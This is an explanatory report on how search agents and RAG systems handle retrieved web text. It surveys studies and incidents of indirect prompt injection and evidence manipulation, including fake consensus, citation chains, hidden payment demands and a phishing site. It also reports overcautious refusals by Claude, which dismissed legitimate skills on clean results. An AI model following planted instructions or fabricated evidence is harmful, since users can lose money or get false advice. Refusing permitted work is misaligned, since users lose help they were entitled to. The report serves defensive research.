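# Who vets what an AI agent reads? Search providers, agent frameworks, model developers and users in retrieval-augmented generation

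## What happens between a search query and an agent's answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to a language model's input, so that the model can draw on them in its answer. A search agent is a language model with a search tool. It chooses what to look up, reads the results, and then writes an answer or takes an action. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer this kind of search. Much of what a search agent reads comes from strangers, since anyone can publish a web page. A page that ranks well for a query can reach the model's input before any person has looked at it.

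Four kinds of organisation handle that text on its way to the user. A search provider sells search results or extracted page text to other companies' software through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. A framework developer makes the agent framework, the software around the model that runs its tools and assembles its input. Research papers also call this software a scaffold or harness. The model developer trains the language model. The application developer combines the model, framework and search service into a product. One company may fill several of these roles.

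A trust boundary is a point in a system where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted component, and where somebody should check or restrict it. For retrieved text, the check would be content screening, which means looking for planted instructions, malware, falsehood or low credibility before the model uses the text. People disagree about who should do the screening, and much of the disagreement is about what each party can see.

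### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer pastes an error message into a coding assistant and asks which library fixes it. The framework builds the model's first input from the application developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool that the model may call, and the programmer's question. Whenever the model's output has the form of a tool call, the framework runs the tool and feeds the result back. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, write this down as a loop. At each step *i* the agent either issues a set of search queries *Qᵢ* or stops and returns a final answer *y*. For each query the search API returns a ranked list of results (*p₁*, …, *pₖ*), and each result has four fields:

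*pⱼ* = (URL, title, snippet, page text)

The snippet is the short summary a search engine shows under a result's title. The page text is whatever the provider could extract from the page, and it is sometimes missing.

The model first writes a query, perhaps the name of the error and the programming language. At this point, the application developer's software holds the whole conversation, and no third-party text has entered it. The useful check is on what the software sends out, because error messages often contain file paths, user names or keys that the search provider does not need.

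The search provider learns very little about the request. Brave sells search results to AI applications, and its documentation, *Service APIs*, allows a query of at most 600 characters and 75 words, along with settings such as country, language and freshness. The request has no field for the conversation or the model's other tools, so Brave cannot tell whether its results will feed a chat reply or a program with access to a company's servers. But the search provider sees more of the web than any other party in the chain. If it keeps its own index, it could compare a page with other pages on the same site, an older copy, or what a human visitor would see in a browser.

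Search providers select what to return by relevance. Brave runs one search, ranks passages from the pages it finds and returns the highest-ranked, up to about 8,192 tokens by default (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). The relevance threshold defaults to "lenient", and for ordinary web searches the adult-content filter is off until the developer sets it. Tavily, another search company that sells to agent builders, returns five results by default, each with a title, URL, content and relevance score, and adds the cleaned text of the whole page on request. In Tavily's default mode, the content field holds a machine-generated summary of the page, so the model may be reading a paraphrase. A relevance score measures how well a page matches the query, so a well-written page of false advice about this error would score very well.

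An agent framework can do little more than reformat search results before passing them on. An older LangChain connector for Tavily has a function called "clean_results", which copies each result's title, URL, content and score into a new record. The equivalent function in LlamaIndex, another widely used framework, wraps each result's content in a document object and attaches the URL. Neither function examines the content. A developer could add a check right after either one. This would be a good place for it because the framework has the text, its source and the list of tools the model could call next, while the search provider doesn't have the list of tools.

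The framework then appends the results to the model's input and runs the model again. The model can compare the results with one another and with what it learned in training, and it can search again if they conflict. It usually cannot tell why a page ranked first, how the page looks in a browser, or whether one person owns three sites that agree.

The loop either ends in an answer or continues with another tool. If the assistant only names a library, the programmer can still look it up. If the assistant has access to the command line, the next step may be an install command, which runs a stranger's code on the programmer's machine. Even a plain answer can do damage when the user trusts it. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The user comes last in the chain and receives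 a few paragraphs with some links. The user can open the links and knows what the project needs, but has not seen the pages that the model read and did not cite.

### Why the boundary is hard to hold

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens and estimates which token comes next:

*P*(*xₜ₊₁* | *x₁*, *x₂*, …, *xₜ*)

By the time the coding assistant answers, that sequence contains the system prompt, the programmer's question, the model's own query and the text of the retrieved pages. The formula treats them all as a single input. Frameworks insert markers to show where each part begins, and model developers train their models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that can fail on unfamiliar input.

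In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C compares prompt injection with an older flaw in websites. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's typing straight into an SQL command, the visitor can type a command of their own and the database will run it. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. A prompt has no such separation, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

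He accepts that marking retrieved text as data, or training models to prioritize their instructions over it, makes an attack harder, but he doubts that either guarantees the attack will fail. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

For the programmer's question, the right library's documentation is full of instructions to run commands, edit files and restart. The user wants the assistant to find those instructions and, in some products, carry them out. A filter that removed every imperative sentence would therefore remove the answer along with the attack. A legitimate instruction differs from a planted one in who wrote it and whom it is meant to benefit, and the wording alone may not reveal either.

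The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early research assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions planted in content that a model will read, meant to make it act for the planter and against the user. In search, the attacker writes the instructions into a public page and may also try to raise its ranking. Someone else then asks an innocent question, the search tool retrieves the page, and the model treats the planted text as orders. The attacker never touches the victim's account or device. Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks could work against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and against test applications they had built. When a user had Bing's chat sidebar open in Edge, text on the current page affected the model even if the user could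 not see it.

The same paper describes staged attacks, in which a short planted instruction makes the model fetch a longer one from another address. Anyone who screens only the first page will miss the longer instruction. Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. That comparison fits an agent with powerful tools but is rather strong for a chatbot that can only reply.

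### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to store debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and the operators had given it permission to write in its own directory so that it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

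Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the operators. The compiler could not indicate which authority it was using for a given file. He considered having it check for sensitive file names but rejected the idea because there were other sensitive files and there would always be new ones. He preferred to use capabilities, objects that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file.

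A search agent is in a similar position. It works with the user's authority over files, mail or a command line, and it reads text from people who have no such authority. If a planted sentence causes it to send a file away, the agent is the deputy. The remedy for Tymshare's compiler does not carry over, though. Engineers could repair the compiler because a system can keep file names and permissions separate, whereas a prompt contains only tokens. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what the surrounding system can do, using ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would take the command line away from a coding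 assistant as soon as it had read a page from the open web, which is safe but removes much of the reason for having the assistant.

### Planted instructions and manipulated evidence

Harmful text can mislead a model without giving it any instructions. In evidence manipulation, an attacker plants false claims, forges authority or fakes agreement between sources.

In one example of indirect prompt injection, a programmer asks an agent about an error, and the agent reads a web page about it that contains a hidden instruction. The instruction, in white text on a white background, is for AI assistants to end their answers with a pancake recipe. The agent gives the programmer the correct fix, followed by a recipe.

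The other case is evidence manipulation. The maker of an invented library called Brackenfix sets up an institute's website, a news page and a forum thread, all praising Brackenfix as the standard cure for this error. None of them addresses an AI system. The assistant finds three sources that agree and recommends Brackenfix, which works, but more slowly than the library most programmers use.

A scanner that looks for commands aimed at the model would catch the pancake line but miss all three Brackenfix pages. A fact-checker would not catch the pancake line, because an order is neither true nor false. Hardy's remedy does not help with Brackenfix either, because the assistant gave the recommendation the programmer asked for without using any permission it should not have used. Restricting the assistant's tools would limit the consequences, but the advice would still be bad.

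Chen and colleagues built their experiments around this distinction, pointing out that a model may reject a planted instruction and still accept a fabricated fact. They study what they call endorsement, where an agent turns manipulated content into a claim or recommendation that the user will trust. One of their tests hides text in parts of a page's code that a browser does not display. In one version the text is a command to the agent, and in the other it is a false statement in the third person. Both versions hide the text in the same place, so any difference in the result comes from the kind of text.

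The rest of their attacks use no commands. One puts the false claim in the search snippet while the page itself stays neutral, which works only if the agent relies on the snippet without checking it against the page. Another uses invented credentials and academic formatting to make a single source look like an institution. A third, "synthetic consensus", is the Brackenfix method, in which several sources of apparently different types support the same claim without mentioning each other. The most elaborate builds a chain in which a review cites a fake authority and a forum post cites both, so that one invention looks like three findings. Across the 13 models they tested, hidden commands almost never worked, while fake consensus and citation chains often did. A product that defends against planted instructions may therefore do little to stop fabricated evidence.

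An agent can also retrieve false evidence when there is no attacker. Dong and colleagues class misinformation, biased content and sponsored advertising as non-adversarial risks, and they count low-quality content farms among the sources that mislead agents. A screen for malicious intent would not catch a careless author's mistakes. An attack can also combine false evidence with planted instructions. Greshake and colleagues found that a planted instruction could lead a model to run further searches for evidence supporting a false claim, and then to summarise the results selectively.

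### A curated collection and the open web

How much screening anyone can do in advance depends on where the documents come from. Dong and colleagues use "RAG" in a narrower sense than the one above, for systems that retrieve from a fixed, locally managed collection, such as a company's manuals or a hospital's guidelines. The owner of such a collection can audit it before anyone uses the system. If the system later gives a wrong answer, the owner can find the document behind the error and correct or delete that document.

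Search over the open web allows neither. The collection is enormous and constantly changing, and a proprietary ranking algorithm that the application developer does not control picks the few pages the model reads. The developer may test the programmer's question on Monday and find good sources, but a new page may rank first on Tuesday. Any check has to happen in the seconds between query and answer, on pages the developer has never seen.

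A curated collection is only as reliable as the material added to it. Greshake and colleagues note that an attacker can also poison the personal or documentation files that an offline system retrieves. A company that loads customer emails into its knowledge base lets outsiders write part of it, though the owner of a collection at least knows how outside text gets in.

Developers can partly curate open-web search by listing permitted sites. Tavily accepts up to 300 domains to include, and Brave's Goggles feature can restrict results to chosen domains or rerank them. For the programmer, a list of official documentation sites would exclude the Brackenfix pages, along with every forum where somebody solved this error last week. The list would also filter only by domain, and even a trusted domain such as GitHub hosts text from millions of strangers.

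### Three ways to arrange the parties

An application developer can buy search results from Brave or Tavily, pass them through LangChain or LlamaIndex, and send them to a model from a separate company. This developer has a copy of every result before the model reads it, and can log, scan, shorten or discard the text. A developer who writes no checks gets only those that the suppliers include.

Under a second arrangement, the model developer hosts the search tool. The application developer switches on web search in the request but does not run the search. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that the API executes it internally. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude may search repeatedly within a single request, and the application developer receives each page's URL, title and age. The page content arrives encrypted. The application developer has to send it back in the next turn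 of the conversation, and the request fails if the content has been modified. The application developer can read page text only in citations, as extracts of up to 150 characters.

A developer who uses this tool therefore cannot scan the retrieved pages for planted instructions before the model reads them. The developer's remaining controls are a list of allowed or blocked domains, a cap on the number of searches, and the system prompt. In newer versions, Claude can write and run code that filters the results before they enter its input. Anthropic presents this as a way to remove irrelevant material and save tokens, not as security screening.

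OpenAI's hosted tool works similarly. Its reasoning models can search, open a page or look for something within a page. The developer gets the answer with its citations and, on request, a complete list of the URLs the model consulted, which is often longer than the citation list. Domain filters accept up to 100 entries. The tool has live access by default, but a setting can restrict it to cached and indexed results. Google supplies both the model and the search engine when Gemini uses Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search*, so it could in principle combine what it knows about a page as a search provider with what it knows about the request as a model developer.

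In the third arrangement, one provider passes on another's search results. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search* describes how to connect Gemini to Exa, an independent search company. The developer gets a key from Exa and includes it in the request to Gemini. Google's service uses up to five of Exa's results by default, and the developer can list up to 1,200 domains to include or exclude. The developer pays Exa as well as Google, and Google labels the arrangement a "Separate Offering" under its cloud agreement. This is closer to a pass-through than to resale, since the developer deals with both companies. Novita AI's *Tavily Search* is closer to resale, because the developer sends the query to Novita's address and Novita returns results in Tavily's format.

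A developer may also get the model through another company. Google Cloud, for example, offers Claude, and it says that developers who use Claude's web search there receive encrypted results, as they would from Anthropic directly. Three companies (Google, Anthropic and the application developer) then stand between the web page and the user. The application developer knows the user best but cannot read the results.

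A company that relays searches to a search provider can add its own checks. Tinfoil, which sells private access to AI models, sends its customers' searches to Exa and offers two optional safeguards. One blocks outgoing queries that contain sensitive information. The other uses a separate model to scan search results and fetched pages for prompt injection and filter out what it finds before the main model reads them. Because this second safeguard looks for planted instructions, the three Brackenfix pages could pass through it.

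## What harmful content do agents meet on the open web?

Researchers have found thousands of public pages containing text written to redirect AI systems, which is the kind of text that scanners for planted instructions, such as Tinfoil's, are meant to detect. Most of this text is crude, and much of it comes from site owners who want AI systems to stay away. The best-documented financial loss came from false technical documentation that apparently contained no commands to a model.

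### Counting planted instructions

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a single server name, such as www.example.com). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches across the pages. After grouping similar matches and inspecting them, they confirmed 12,075 as instructions aimed at an AI system. These appeared on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight in every million pages and eleven in every million hosts.

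More than half of the matches were false alarms, because tutorials, documentation and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Some harmless pages also address AI agents directly, so a scanner that blocked all such text would block them too. For example, *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a request that AI agents treat its examples as educational and not follow them.

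Google ran a similar scan and published the results in April 2026. It searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for known phrases. Gemini then checked whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in Google's malicious category rose by 32%. Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also did not say whether it had adjusted for the editions' different sizes. One change over three months is weak evidence of a trend, although Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

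Both scans start from phrases that researchers already know, so they miss new wording. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their method can also miss instructions in other languages, disguised text and text inside images. A site could show its instructions only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. The counts end in October 2025 and February 2026.

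An archive may also contain pages that an agent will never read. Khodayari and colleagues found that planted instructions were least common among the 10,000 most popular domains and were concentrated in domains ranked between 100,000 and 1 million. An agent whose search provider favours popular sites should therefore meet planted instructions less often than they occur in the archive, unless an attacker has pushed a page up the search rankings.

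### What the planted text is for

To study what the injections were meant to do, Khodayari and colleagues added examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. They found these examples by searching for chosen phrases, so the examples help show what people plant but not how common it is. The table shows how many injections had each aim. Its rows add up to more than the total because some injections had more than one.

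| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse this page or train on it |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale word in a form or reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
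| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 | Give only positive reviews, or treat this page as the authority |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Site operators had planted about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Another 18% were in material that third parties had posted on a platform, such as job adverts, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts. The typical author is therefore a publisher trying to spoil automated copying of the site. That aim may be reasonable, but the injection can still harm someone whose assistant reads the page to answer a question and returns nonsense.

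Google found a similar mixture. Some authors wanted AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, some asked for extra context in summaries, and others promoted their own businesses. One author tried to lure AI readers to a page that streams endless text. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant, but it judged that most of these authors were experimenting or playing pranks. It saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that security researchers published in 2025.

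The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* treated the two reports as a sign that traps for AI agents were slowly becoming more common on the web. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten sites that Forcepoint found by searching the live web for four common phrases. Two try to obtain money, one with step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal and the other by leading to a donation link. A third site contains a command to delete files, a fourth contains a request for an API key, and a fifth tries to send the agent to an administrator's page. The other five try to make the model refuse, produce odd text, credit an author or send visitors to a particular site.

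Sewani classes all ten as attacks, but several look more like the pranks and protests in Google's scan. One contains a request for a poem about corn if the model will not stay silent about copyrighted text. The page with a request for an API key also contains an instruction not to reveal a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a puzzle. Sewani gives no evidence that an AI system obeyed any of the ten.

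He also suggests that the reuse of templates across sites points to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections and that one template appeared on half of the hosts. But they saw no sign of coordination, and people may simply copy a trick they have read about. Sewani describes one redirect to a named website as among the most widely deployed patterns, but Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 copies of what looks like the same instruction, all on one host.

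Unit 42's main example, reported in December 2025, has a clearer criminal purpose. A page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page claimed that a compliance team had already validated the ad, and repeated the word "approved" many times. The text was meant to fool an AI system that reviews ads, which would put at risk anyone who later saw the ad and paid. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked against a deployed ad checker. It bases its severity ratings, including "critical", on what the attacker wanted rather than on the damage done. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks both use their reports to promote products against these attacks, so they have a reason to present a planted sentence as a serious threat.

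### How often models obey

About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, which are technical information that a server sends with a page but a browser does not display. A search agent that receives only extracted page text would not normally receive them. Other people hid the text in the page itself with matching colours, tiny fonts or overlapping elements. By January 2026, about a third of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements had gone, and Khodayari and colleagues could see only 236 when they loaded the pages in a browser.

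Hidden text matters more when software reduces a page to plain text, because invisible sentences then look like any others. The team tested this with 100 injections, 13 models and four page formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. In each run a model had to summarise the page, and a person checked whether it followed the planted instruction instead. Models did so in 81 runs, or about 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML, the page's code, which still contains signs that text was hidden. Small open models followed the planted instruction most often, in 8% of their plain-text runs.

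The figure for HTML makes the models look safer than they are, because one HTML run in five ended in an error when the page was too long for the model, which therefore never had a chance to follow the planted instruction. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway. The models had no tools and produced only a summary, so the experiment cannot measure how often an agent would go on to spend money or send a file.

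Injections also tend to remain in place. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained the planted text in that copy. A search provider that compared pages with last year's copies to detect sudden changes would therefore miss many of them.

### A payment scam and a fake website

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company analysed in mid-2026. In both, the attackers filled their pages with search keywords so that agents would find them.

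The first campaign used a documentation site for an invented Python library, with keywords that matched searches about installing packages and fixing errors. According to the site, a particular error meant the user needed a $3 developer licence. The attackers repeated this claim in text positioned outside the visible page and in structured data, which normally helps search engines identify things like products and prices. An agent trying to fix the error might then treat the payment as a routine step. It could pay by card or in cryptocurrency, and after a cryptocurrency payment the page displayed a fake API key.

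Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. SC Media reports that the other sites asked for small payments on pretexts such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses. The repositories may be important to the scheme because few agents would search for an invented library unless they had already seen its name.

This campaign combines planted instructions with false evidence. Human visitors could also see the demand for payment, so a filter that removed every hidden sentence would still leave the false claim that the error required a licence.

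To test the scam, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments. Its standing instructions were to help developers and to choose its own tools. It had no spending limit, but the test used no real money. Zscaler tried the agent with 26 models, and four paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler did not report how many times it ran each model, so a model that refused might have paid on another attempt. A product that asks users to confirm each purchase would give them a chance to stop the payment.

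The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. The fake site's structured data listed DeBank's real domain as the publisher. Its hidden text contained instructions for models to rank the site first for DeBank searches and not to mention the word in the address that showed it was fake.

For this test, Zscaler removed the payment tools, gave the models the text of several pages and asked which addresses they could trust for DeBank. All 26 models rejected the fake site when the genuine one was among the pages. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. A search provider can therefore protect a model by returning the genuine site next to the fake. But the test was probably easier than real use, because it asked the models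 directly about trust, while a user might just ask how to log in to DeBank.

Zscaler identified no victim of either campaign, although it calls its results evidence of "measurable real-world impact". The cryptocurrency wallet in the payment scam had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam requested, and Zscaler suspects that those payments came from earlier attacks. The AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), nevertheless states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses, so anyone who counts incidents from the database could record a sandbox test as a theft.

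### The lost wallet

The $2,500 loss that Dong and colleagues describe involved real money. They cite a thread on X by the victim, who uses the name r_ocky.eth. He posted it on 21 November 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, and also published his conversation with ChatGPT. The amount of the loss is self-reported.

Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, reconstruct the events from the thread and the conversation. The victim asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a token on Solana, a cryptocurrency network. The first versions were harmless. He then specified that the program had to buy through pump.fun, a trading site that had no official API for trading. ChatGPT supplied code that sent his wallet's private key, which gives control of the money, to a fraudulent API. The code contained errors, and he needed several rounds of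 corrections with ChatGPT before it ran. Within 30 minutes, someone had emptied the wallet. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, he admitted that he had been in a hurry and had used his main wallet. He reported the fraudulent code repository to GitHub, which quickly removed it.

Accounts differ on where ChatGPT got the address. Azuma (2024), in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, reports that Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, blamed "AI poisoning", meaning that scammers had corrupted the model's training data. Chen, Saba and colleagues also treat the case as a training-data problem, and their tests show that this can happen. They gave four models coding requests based on known scam sites, without any search tool, and 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address.

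In this case, though, ChatGPT more likely found the address through search. A CryptoSlate editor noted that the victim's screenshot includes a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had searched the web. Yu also said that the scammers had registered the domain only two months earlier, around September 2024. The training data for all the models that Chen, Saba and colleagues audited, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, ended before August 2024. If the victim's version of ChatGPT had a similar cutoff, it could not have learned the address in training.

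The scammers had posted documentation for their API on GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, all sites that programmers use. This resembles the fake agreement around Brackenfix, except that this product stole money. Scans for prompt-injection phrases would miss such documentation. It may be a small part of a much larger supply of bad sources, since Dong and colleagues rated 4.3% of top-ranked search results as coming from low-credibility sites. In August 2025, nine months after the theft, Chen, Saba and colleagues found the scam still running at a slightly different address.

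## How often do bad search results change what an agent says?

The false documentation behind the stolen wallet did its damage in two stages. The search tool, if that was the route, had to return the page, and the model then had to rely on it:

*P*(bad answer) = *P*(search returns the page) × *P*(answer follows the page, once returned)

Most experiments measure only the second factor. Researchers put a bad page into an agent's search results themselves and measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the planted content produces a bad outcome they defined in advance. In two detailed studies of search agents, ASR ranged from 0% to 90.5%, depending on the model, the framework and the kind of content.

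### One bad page among real results

Dong and colleagues built SafeSearch, a benchmark with 300 test cases. Each case starts with an ordinary question, such as which antivirus program protects Windows 11 best against ransomware. The model o4-mini generates a way for the answer to go wrong, guidelines for a web page that could cause it, and a checklist for judging the answer. GPT-4.1-mini then writes the page. When the agent searches, it receives Google's top five results with the planted page added at the end. GPT-4.1-mini also grades the answers, and on a sample of 200, its grades matched those of two human reviewers 96% and 98% of the time.

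The cases cover misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful advice and planted instructions, with 60 of each. Dong and colleagues ran every case three times with 17 models from 2025, nine proprietary and eight open.

They also compared three frameworks. The simplest, a search workflow, sends the user's question to Google word for word and gives the model whatever comes back. With tool calling, the model writes its own queries and can search up to three times. The deep research framework splits the question into parts, searches for each part and checks whether it has enough information, in a loop that runs up to three times.

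GPT-4.1-mini gave the bad answer in 90.5% of runs with the search workflow, 77.8% with tool calling and 57.4% with deep research. Without the planted page, the average rate across all the agents was 0.81%, so the page caused nearly all of the failures. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of framework. With the search workflow, the rate ranged from 18.4% for GPT-5 to 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

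Dong and colleagues tried deep research with five models, and for four of them it gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the three frameworks. The exception was GPT-5-mini, whose ASR was 4.9% with tool calling, 16.1% with deep research and 18.9% with the search workflow. A developer who moved GPT-5-mini from tool calling to deep research for safety would have made it more vulnerable.

### Why more searching helped

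Deep research also searches more than the other frameworks, which could explain most of its advantage. To check, Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a budget of three, six or nine searches in both tool calling and deep research. The agent could stop early in one version and had to use the whole budget in the other. The table shows the resulting ASRs.

| Framework | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
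|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, may stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Tool calling, must use all | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, may stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use all | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

When the model could stop early, a larger search budget made no difference to tool calling, because the model usually stopped before it needed the extra searches. When tool calling and deep research both had to use every search, tool calling was safer at all three budgets. Deep research seems to have done better in the main test largely because it used more of its budget.

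The test's design favours extra searching, though, because the planted page appears only in the first set of results. Every later search adds real pages and no more planted ones. On the web, a second query on the same topic could return another page by the same author. When Dong and colleagues forced three searches and planted the page in the third instead of the first, the attack success rate (ASR) rose.

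Returning more results per search also helped, because the planted page then made up a smaller share of what the model read. This fits Zscaler's test of 26 models, all of which rejected the fake DeBank site when the genuine one was also among the pages.

The number of searches is a poor predictor of attack success rate (ASR) across different models. In tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro searched most, at 4.9 times per question, and had an ASR of 9.1%. GPT-5.4-mini searched 1.4 times per question and had an ASR of 0.8%.

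### False evidence works better than planted instructions

In SafeSearch, misinformation misled agents most often and planted instructions least often. With the search workflow, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 72.9% for misinformation and 55.3% for planted instructions. With deep research, the averages were 57.1% and 10.5%. The rate for planted instructions may have fallen so steeply because deep research has one model call read the pages and write up its findings for the next. That write-up is likely to leave out instructions to the reader but can still include false claims.

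The benchmark probably understates the gap. Dong and colleagues kept a case only if Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered safely without the planted page and was fooled with it. To get 60 usable cases, they had to generate 318 for misinformation and 883 for planted instructions. This filter removed most of the weak instructions before the main test.

Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by using the same questions for every kind of attack. Their test framework, SearchGEO, has 44 questions, split evenly between health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they invented a product or service, and they counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended it, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional". They replaced the first of ten search results with planted material, or the first three when an attack needed several sources.

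The team tested 13 models, most of them released in the first half of 2026, against the five attack modes described earlier. Hidden text comes in two versions. The table gives the ASR for each attack, averaged over all 13 models and separately for three of them.

| Planted material | Average | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
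| Hidden false statement | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the snippet only | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Forged authority, one source | 14.2% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Fake consensus, three sources | 24.8% | 2.3% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Forged authority with a citation chain | 37.2% | 2.3% | 29.5% | 65.9% |
| All attacks | 13.4% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 31.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate (ASR), 0.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest. Gemini 3 Flash was more susceptible to hidden false statements, which succeeded eight times, than to hidden commands, which succeeded once in 44 cases.

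Success also varied by subject. Across all the models, the citation chain worked in 65.7% of cases on consumer technology and 18.2% on finance.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted sources with Gemini 3 Flash. With fake consensus, the attack success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single forged authority two or three times had almost no effect, and the position of the sources in the results made no significant difference. A framework would therefore gain little from removing duplicate pages. It would need to detect whether differently written pages have the same author.

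An attack can also influence an answer without getting the product recommended. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's goal, from 0 to 1. A neutral mention of the product scores 0.25, and presenting it as a serious option alongside the standard advice scores 0.5. In 15.0% of cases where the citation chain failed, the answer had still moved by at least 0.3.

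### How the resistant models differ

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini both resisted nearly every attack in SearchGEO's main test, apparently for different reasons. Claude flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini ran few searches, so Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training.

Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users can extend with add-ons called skills. They asked each model to recommend a skill for ten high-stakes tasks, and planted three sources that named the same nonexistent skill. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake skill all ten times and gave the command to install it, while Claude never recommended it. Across 18 similar cases in three agent ecosystems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 fakes, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted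 16 and Claude accepted none.

GPT-5.4-mini's training data probably covered common supplements and password managers, which gave the model a basis for discounting an unknown brand. The data would have included much less about add-ons for a new assistant. If so, the model's 0.8% in the main test is weak evidence of how it would do on subjects newer than its training data, which are the ones people most need search for.

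Claude's caution also made it less helpful. When Chen and colleagues repeated the ten tasks with clean search results, Claude gave no useful answer to any of them. In eight, it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. For four tasks, the team also tried versions in which the skill could only read information, for example by summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. The false dismissals stopped, but three of the four answers were still unhelpful. Claude made no such mistakes in 11 clean checks on another agent and on ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. An ASR doesn't measure this problem, because it counts a refusal as a failed attack whether or not the refusal helps the user.

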